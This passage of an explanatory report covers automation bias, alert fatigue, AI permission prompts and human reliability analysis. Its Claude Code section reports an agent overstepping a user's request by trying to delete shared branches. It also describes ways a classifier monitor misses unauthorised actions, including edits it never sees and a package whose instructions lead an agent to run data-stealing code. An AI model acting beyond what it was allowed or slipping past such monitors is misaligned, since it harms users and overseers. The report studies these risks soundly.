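The same problem occurs outside medicine. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make half of its recommendations wrong. About half of the participants also saw an explanation of how each feature of the car had affected the recommendation.

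Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Switching made their answers worse overall, as one would expect when the advice is no better than a coin toss. Participants varied a lot, and 53% never gave up a right answer. The task was easy to take lightly, because a wrong price harmed nobody and participants got no feedback on their answers. People might be more careful when deciding whether to shut down a reactor.

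### Why people follow wrong advice

Checking takes effort, and a ready answer lets people skip it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Eye tracking in the mammogram study only weakly supports this explanation. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

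Another reason people accept wrong advice is that the AI has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much they contributed to these results. Parasuraman's 1993 study of the simulated engine display is better evidence because it varied the automation's reliability. People can also accept wrong advice without long experience of good advice, since the British mammogram readers had hardly used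 AI before.

Anchoring means that people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. People who commit to their own answer before seeing the advice can still be swayed by it, although they should be much safer if anchoring were the main cause. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) reports that about two-thirds of people changed their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions when a robot disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told people that its abilities were limited. None of the trials with doctors, mammogram readers or car prices randomly varied whether the advice came before or after a person's own judgement, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

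People may also check less when they don't feel responsible for the outcome. In the car study, participants who held the AI more responsible made more right-to-wrong switches. Skitka and Mosier found in 2000 that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but that only having to follow a procedure did not have the same protective effect.

### Rejecting correct advice

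A person can also be too sceptical. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the example of drone operators, who can lose the drone by ignoring a valid warning of signal jamming or abort the mission unnecessarily by believing a false one. In the table above, the operator keeps 120 wrong answers despite correct advice and gives up 70 right answers after wrong advice, so she makes more errors by rejecting advice than by accepting it.

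Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* highlights that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

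Some of the doctors probably ignored good advice. But they also had to decide what to ask the model, and a poor question can produce a poor answer. The trial did not separate these two problems, which need different solutions.

Campagner and colleagues have more direct evidence of rejection. In one of their four studies, many clinicians interpreting MRI scans kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. The researchers measured this tendency by comparing the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds of correcting it. The result was 6.94 for the MRI readers, whereas it would be 1 for the operator in the table, who corrects half of such errors. Designing only against automation bias would have made the MRI readers more suspicious of the AI and probably less accurate.

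### Slow expert review

Most of these experiments give people seconds or minutes to decide. Stein writes about nuclear regulators, who may spend months reviewing a reactor's safety case and could soon have an AI to summarise documents, check them against the rules and flag anomalies. He accepts that slow review has advantages, since nobody has to decide in a hurry, several people examine the same finding, and reviewers must write down their reasons.

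In this setting, the hazard is habituation rather than time pressure. A reviewer whose AI has been right for two years may stop sampling the original documents and treat the absence of a flag as evidence that there is no problem. Written reasons offer little protection if the reviewer copied them from the AI. Adding reviewers may not help much either, because each can assume another has checked. Stein cites Skitka and Mosier's finding that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

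This argument is plausible but largely untested. Few regulators use AI in this way yet, so Stein has no measurements of reviewers and relies on research into faster-paced jobs. To test the argument, he suggests that an agency could occasionally insert errors into the AI's output without warning and record how many the reviewers catch. He would also track how often reviewers accept or change the AI's findings. The inserted errors are the better test, since reviewers might change fewer findings because the AI has improved.

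### Which remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record against wrong advice. In the 2023 trial, the biased AI's advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and concluded that explanations can increase trust, even in incorrect recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were no less affected by biased answers, although the estimates are very imprecise.

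Matschak and colleagues offer a reason. Among participants with equal trust in the AI, those who found it more transparent switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often. But participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and were more inclined to hold it responsible, and these tendencies went with more switches. On balance, people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers.

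Only the explanations were randomly assigned, however. Participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, so they may have rated the AI highly because they had followed it. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching from a right answer to a wrong one was 0.105, below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people. The study is therefore decent evidence that explanations do not reliably help, but not that they do harm.

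The effect of training is harder to judge. The Pakistani physicians made serious errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. Stein reports that aviation training works better when pilots experience deliberately induced automation failures than when instructors only warn them, but that even this doesn't eliminate the bias. Professional experience gave partial protection in Dratsch's experiment, but Jackson, Brown and colleagues found inconsistent effects across studies.

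Several researchers recommend that people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. In the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. It is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes users pause and think before they decide. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

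Deciding first could also make people defend wrong answers, as the MRI readers seem to have done, but it doesn't always. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians assessed patients with chest pain and then revised their decisions with help from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for the other. Writing down a first answer also takes time, so Stein would require it only for findings that matter to safety. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as the AI doesn't decide which findings matter.

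Uncertainty displays, like the one Helldin tested with drivers, can also serve as nudges, prompts that steer people without restricting them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

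This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the light made the difference. Another problem is that the ratings were the average judgement of three other language models. The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and independent models had a good chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar data may make the same one, and the doctor would see a green light. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a much better test.

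Engineers can also change the AI so that its errors are ones people tend to catch. Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a wrong mark but seldom catch a cancer that the AI fails to mark. The simplest way to do this is to lower the score at which the AI marks an area, but that produces more marks. Readers already took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none, and the more often marks are wrong, the less reason readers have to look closely at them.

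## What happens when an AI raises too many alerts or approval requests?

Most of the extra marks that a more sensitive AI puts on mammograms will be on healthy tissue, because few mammograms show cancer. Likewise, most of the extra alerts from any AI that warns about rare problems will be false alarms, which explains much of the resulting alert fatigue.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 patients for a dangerous condition that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of those who don't (its specificity). It therefore flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. The doctor gets about 59 alerts, of which 9 are real.

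The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, is 15% here. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 10% of the patients had it, the same AI would produce 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts would be real.

If checking an alert takes ten minutes, 59 alerts take almost ten hours, or more than an hour for each sick patient found. A doctor who dismisses an alert unread will be right 85% of the time, and she can spend the ten minutes she saves on patients she already knows are ill. If she is wrong, the harm may appear hours later, during someone else's shift. Each dismissal is reasonable from her point of view, but if she dismisses all 59 alerts, she misses nine sick patients.

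One way to try to miss fewer patients is to lower the score at which the AI raises an alert. The table compares the AI's setting above with a more sensitive one, on a ward where staff have time to check 30 alerts.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| True alerts | 9 | 9.5 |
| False alerts | 49.5 | 198 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 5% |
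| Sick patients found in 30 checks | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The lower threshold flags slightly more sick patients, but the staff find fewer than a third as many, assuming they pick alerts at random. If the AI ranked its alerts and staff checked the highest scores first, a lower threshold would do no harm.

Staff might respond to a smaller share of alerts even if they had unlimited time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people may match how often they respond to how often responding is useful. In the example, staff would then act on 15% of alerts at the original threshold and 5% at the lower one, and would find even fewer patients.

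Hospitals still tend to choose sensitive alert settings. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, people who govern alerts but mostly don't have to answer them said their biggest concern was an alert failing to fire when it should. Clinicians said that, as a result, they overrode most alerts, whether or not the alerts were appropriate.

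### Sepsis alerts

Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives, so many American hospitals use software to predict it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model performed poorly in a study of 38,455 hospital stays, summarised in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which found that it caught 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

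Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It did better than the old model at every site, but when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

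Correct alerts were often useful because they came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics or tests for suspected sepsis. But patients without an alert could still have sepsis. At the University of Michigan, researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the model could not score them reliably without an early blood test.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a Boston hospital network, describes a real case close to the made-up example. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of the 31,951 hospital stays studied. The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%, so 14.5% of flagged patients, about one in seven, had sepsis. When the predictions were assessed hour by hour instead of once per patient, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.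 The hourly figure is closer to a clinician's experience, though it may overstate the number of interruptions if the software doesn't raise a new alert each hour.

Neither study measured how clinicians responded, and the model ran silently in Boston. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a report that staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this to alert fatigue and workflow burden as much as to the model.

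Other sepsis alerts seem to have helped. A study of TREWS, which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, so the patients they reached first may have differed from the others. A randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand avoids this problem, but the gain in speed was modest. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients in the machine-learning alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

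### Right and wrong overrides

A person overrides an alert by rejecting it, rightly or wrongly. A high override rate may mean that doctors are tired and ignoring good warnings, or that they are paying attention and many of the warnings are bad.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing software in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. They judged most overrides of drug allergy alerts appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. All five studies that examined harm from drugs linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

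*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of these warnings. When the researchers checked 289 of the overrides against patients' records, they could justify only 85 (29%). A hospital that switched these alerts off because of its high override rate would have removed warnings that doctors needed.

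More recent override rates are lower for some targeted alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 that warned about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology. The patient's history may matter more than the doctor's specialty. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's figures imply a rate of about 4% for other patients. The doctors seem to have been using their judgement rather than ignoring alerts out of fatigue, although a patient who has tolerated a drug so far can still be harmed by it later.

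The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are hard to interpret. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and the reason they gave most often was that they intended to repeat the measurement. This is good practice if they do repeat it, but otherwise the reason only serves to dismiss the alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers track how many alerts staff receive, how many call for action, and what happens to patients afterwards, instead of relying on the override rate.

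### Workload or repetition?

Doctors may override too many alerts because they are overloaded or because they have seen the same alert too often. These causes need different remedies. Redesigning an alert can get the attention of doctors who have stopped noticing it, but it will not help those who have too much to read.

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received over a million reminders about recommended care between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

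The researchers also followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether clinicians gradually stopped responding. Responses peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients need flu vaccination less as the season goes on.

These results suggest that people tire of uninformative alerts rather than of alerts as such. However, the researchers did not read the alerts and used repetition as a sign that an alert was uninformative. A yearly count of visits is also a poor measure of how rushed a doctor was on a particular afternoon. Ancker and colleagues cite a study that did find a gradual decline, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

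People can also give up on alerts altogether. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said there was no fatigue because the alerts weren't effective and nobody relied on them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse and breathing, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting, and in some hospitals staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

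### Fewer and better-sorted alerts

Removing uninformative alerts is a natural remedy, but people may still override most of the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%.

Muting is simpler, since the software only has to stay quiet for some hours after each alert. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of sepsis alerts, but not the high share that were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting also made the model worse at separating, hour by hour, patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Their measure of this fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They think this happens because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their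 stay, which then mutes the true one. A hospital could avoid this by letting a sharp rise in the model's score trigger an alert during the silence, though the study did not test that.

Alerts can also differ in how much they require of the recipient. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai hospital where rule-based software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024 and sorted them into three levels.

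| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The 97% comes from the software blocking prescriptions, so it isn't evidence that doctors paid attention. The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so the extra step doesn't explain the whole gap between 1% and 54%. But the reminders made up 42% of all alerts and changed almost nothing, which makes them good candidates for removal. At the warning level, an online pharmacist could reject a doctor's written reason, but the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds. Pharmacists with 30 seconds per case are exposed to the same fatigue as the doctors.

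ISA-18.2, the alarm standard for process industries that the International Society of Automation first published in 2009, reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. It treats about six alarms an hour as likely to be acceptable for one operator and about twelve as the most she can manage. These limits come from industrial experience rather than controlled trials, and they suit someone whose main job is to watch a process. The definition may be more useful than the numbers, because it implies that a message should not interrupt the operator if the designers of the chemical plant's AI cannot say what she should do about it.

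### Approving an agent's commands

Doctors under pressure reject alerts, and developers under pressure approve requests. In both cases the quickest click lets the work continue.

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe.

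Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, which suggests that people engage more when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in ordinary language, and users usually have opinions about them. The rejection rate doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous step in a plan, since they may reject plans because they want the work done differently.

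To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

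Anthropic paid for the study and published it to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in a practice environment, and someone guarding their own company's database would probably check more carefully. A clearly dangerous command is also an easy case for a classifier. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the test at random, so the decline over a session may partly reflect who was still working after 50 prompts. If real developers caught clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

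Many developers had stopped reviewing requests anyway, avoiding the interruptions much as the nurses had by disabling alarms. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which are among the most powerful actions it can take.

### Remedies for approval requests

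Approving whole plans instead of single steps would reduce the number of decisions, but users can miss a dangerous step if the plan is vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user might have meant only those on their own machine. A user could easily approve a plan with the same wording. Plans therefore need to list every irreversible step, and any departure from the plan needs a separate check.

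Companies could also plant commands as a routine safeguard, much as Stein proposes inserting errors to test nuclear reviewers. Airports already use software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting raises the base rate of commands worth refusing. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the company adds ten harmless fakes, the user sees something worth refusing about once in 90 prompts. But Anthropic planted one command per tester to measure attention, so its study can't show that regular planting would improve attention.

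Anthropic's remedy was to take most of the decisions away from the user. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions. It sees the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A quick filter, which errs towards blocking, checks each of these actions first, and any action it flags gets a slower review. In Anthropic's tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

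When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will also be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier will block about four harmless actions for each dangerous one. These false alarms burden the user less because they go to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. The system alerts the user only if the agent gets stuck, for instance after three blocks in a row.

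Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, while large organisations could still opt in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

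The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode's classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He describes a downloaded software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data. The classifier could treat this as ordinary setup work. Willison would rather limit what agents can reach, so that a bad command can do little damage. Where practical, that seems the sounder protection, because it doesn't depend on a person or a classifier noticing the bad command.

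According to a company's summary of the preprint *Measuring the Permission Gate*, auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions in a harsher test that used deliberately ambiguous situations, largely because file edits never reached the classifier. Anthropic describes this as a design choice, since developers can review and reverse edits inside a project.

Automated screening moves the hazard from the person who approves requests to the people who write and check the rules. A bad default rule affects every session that uses it, whereas a careless developer endangers their own project. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, and customers can add exceptions and name the servers they trust. Some of the choices are careful, such as having auto mode ignore users' own rules that would let almost any command through. The handbook also notes that a downloaded project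 cannot switch on auto mode through its own settings.

Checking the rules is harder than writing them, because a missed error produces no alert to investigate. At the Shanghai hospital, the software flagged two to four wrong doses of a children's nasal spray each month in early 2024. Pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April, and the software flagged 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors dropped or changed 85% of the prescriptions it flagged for this reason, although they could usually have kept them by writing an explanation. The old rule had probably been missing thousands of wrong doses, and even a doctor who read every alert carefully would not have found out.

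## How is human error probability estimated when operators use AI advice?

Safety engineers who rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes eventually have to estimate how often that person will miss one. STPA omits this estimate by design. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is meant to provide it, and most HRA methods come from nuclear power, where regulators want numerical estimates. These methods are older than today's AI advisers, and specialists disagree about whether analysts can still use them unchanged.

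### What the number is for

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant will have a serious accident. Suppose the cooling valve at the chemical plant sticks shut once in ten years. The operator fails to start the backup cooling in 2% of those cases, and when that happens, an emergency relief system also fails 1% of the time. The vessel would then burst 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years. If the operator really fails 20% of the time, it would burst once in 5,000 years.

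The operator's 2% comes from human reliability analysis (HRA). Analysts first define a human failure event, which is the failure as it appears in the risk assessment, such as "the operators do not start backup cooling within 20 minutes". Then they estimate its human error probability in that situation. Some of these events happen long before the accident, as when a technician leaves the backup valve closed after maintenance.

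The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk assessments to review plants' requests to change their licences and to judge how serious inspection findings are, according to its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. An incorrect human error probability in these assessments can therefore change what a plant is allowed to do.

### THERP and its five levels of dependence

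Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the best-known early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), as a handbook in 1983. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and looks up each step's error probability in the handbook's tables. She then adjusts the probabilities for conditions such as stress and inexperience, arranges the steps in a branching tree, and allows for the chance that someone notices and corrects a mistake.

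Multiplying the probabilities of two failures is only valid if the failures are independent. An operator who has misread the situation at one step will probably misread it at the next, and a colleague who trusts her may not check her work. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence. In the table, *N* is the probability that the second task would fail on its own, and the last two columns assume that each task alone fails once in 100 attempts.

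| Dependence | Probability that the second task fails after the first has failed | With *N* = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The three formulas in the middle are weighted averages. Low dependence, for instance, treats the second failure as certain in one case out of 20 and independent of the first in the other 19. Swain and Guttmann chose the weights by judgement.

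The choice of dependence level can easily matter more than everything else in the analysis. Moving from zero to high dependence can raise the estimated chance that two safeguards both fail from one in 10,000 to one in 200. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, criticise the levels because a slight shift in an analyst's opinion can make the calculated risk jump.

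### SPAR-H

David Gertman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory wrote SPAR-H for the NRC in 2005 as a quicker method. It has only two starting error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the starting probability by a number for each of eight performance-influencing factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the quality of the displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. For example, high stress doubles the probability of a diagnosis error, and barely adequate time multiplies it by ten.

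Several bad factors together can push the result to 1 or beyond. With barely adequate time (×10), a highly complex problem (×5) and high stress (×2), the combined multiplier is 100, and 0.01 × 100 = 1. SPAR-H therefore uses a correction when three or more factors are adverse. If *N* is the starting value and *M* the combined multiplier, the error probability is

*N* × *M* / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1).

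Here the formula gives 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50. It keeps the result below 1 however bad the conditions are, but it is a mathematical convenience and isn't based on observations of how crews behave when everything goes wrong at once.

SPAR-H uses THERP's formulas for dependence. The analyst picks the level of dependence by asking whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether anything new prompts the crew to think again.

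### ATHEANA

Both of these methods start from a task and estimate how likely people are to get it wrong. With ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC also developed, analysts start from a dangerous action and look for situations in which competent people would take it. They call such a situation an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and performance-influencing factors that makes the wrong action look right. The crew of Air France 447 faced an error-forcing context, because the stall warning stopped when the pilot pulled up and returned when he correctly lowered the nose.

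ATHEANA's search follows the operator's thinking through four stages. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lists these as monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning, and response implementation. To calculate the error probability, the analyst multiplies the probability of each error-forcing context by the probability of the unsafe action in that context, then adds the results. ATHEANA is good at finding errors of commission, which in HRA include any harmful action, not only following wrong advice. It takes more work than looking up values in a table, and the probability of the action within each context still comes largely from expert judgement.

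### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC published its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, in full in October 2022. *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes how the method divides any critical task into five macrocognitive functions, the kinds of mental work that the task needs. AI advice can contribute to a failure in any of them, as the stuck valve example shows.

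| Function | What the operators have to do | How AI advice could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the low cooling flow | The AI leaves the flow alarm out of its summary |
| Understanding | Realise that the valve has stuck | The AI reports a faulty sensor |
| Decisionmaking | Choose to start backup cooling | The AI recommends waiting |
| Action execution | Open the backup valve | The AI has already changed the valve's setting |
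| Interteam coordination | Send field workers to free the valve | The field workers have an older AI summary than the control room |

IDHEAS-ECA uses 20 performance-influencing factors to describe the situation. Three of them (information reliability, scenario familiarity and task complexity) set a base error probability for each function. The others raise that probability. IDHEAS-ECA adds their effects, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Two factors that each make errors five times as likely would together make them 25 times as likely in SPAR-H (5 × 5) and nine times as likely in IDHEAS-ECA (1 + 4 + 4).

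The analyst then combines two ways to fail:

HEP = 1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*)

*Pc* is the probability that the operators make a mistake despite having enough time, and *Pt* is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. If both are 0.02, the human error probability is about 0.04. Time pressure counts towards *Pc*, because hurried people make more mistakes even when they finish in time.

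EMBRACE, Kim and colleagues' method from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, uses response times recorded in simulators to estimate the time-related part of human error probability, which is the probability that operators run out of time. If operators typically need *Tr* minutes and have *Ta* minutes available, this probability is 1 − Φ(ln(*Ta* / *Tr*) / 0.34), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, an operator who typically needs 10 minutes and has 20 runs out of time in about 2% of cases.

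This probability falls to about 0.1% if AI advice saves the operator three minutes, but rises to about 20% if she spends five extra minutes checking the advice. Skipping the check saves time but makes her more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, which raises *Pc*. An analyst who assumes that the AI saves time should therefore not also assume that the operator checks its advice.

### What AI advice adds

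An operator with an AI adviser can fail in two ways that an unaided operator cannot, by following wrong advice or by overriding right advice. *PSA Integration* therefore suggests a four-way branch in the risk assessment wherever an AI advises, covering whether the AI is right or wrong and whether the operator follows or overrides it. *Human Reliability Analysis*, from the same set of online notes, lists a third new event, accepting something the AI has made up. For the calculation, this counts as following wrong advice.

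The analyst now needs a separate error probability for each kind of advice. SPAR-H comes close to providing one for wrong advice. It multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 50 if the displays lack necessary information or mislead the operator, and by 10 if they are merely poor. A base probability of 0.01 therefore becomes 0.5 or 0.1. A wrong AI diagnosis shown beside correct instruments fits neither description exactly, and the analyst's choice between them changes the estimate fivefold.

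An operator who accepted the AI's "faulty sensor" diagnosis at 2:00 is more likely to accept it again at 2:15. Her error probability is therefore conditional on both the current advice and her earlier actions.

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, an AI gives wrong advice 2% of the time. The operator catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct advice.

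The operator follows wrong advice in 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 of cases and overrides right advice in 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 of cases. Together, the operator and the AI err in 0.0218 of cases, or about one in 46. The table varies one of these inputs at a time.

| Change | Follows wrong advice | Overrides right advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0120 | 0.0098 | 0.0218 |
| AI wrong 1% of the time | 0.0060 | 0.0099 | 0.0159 |
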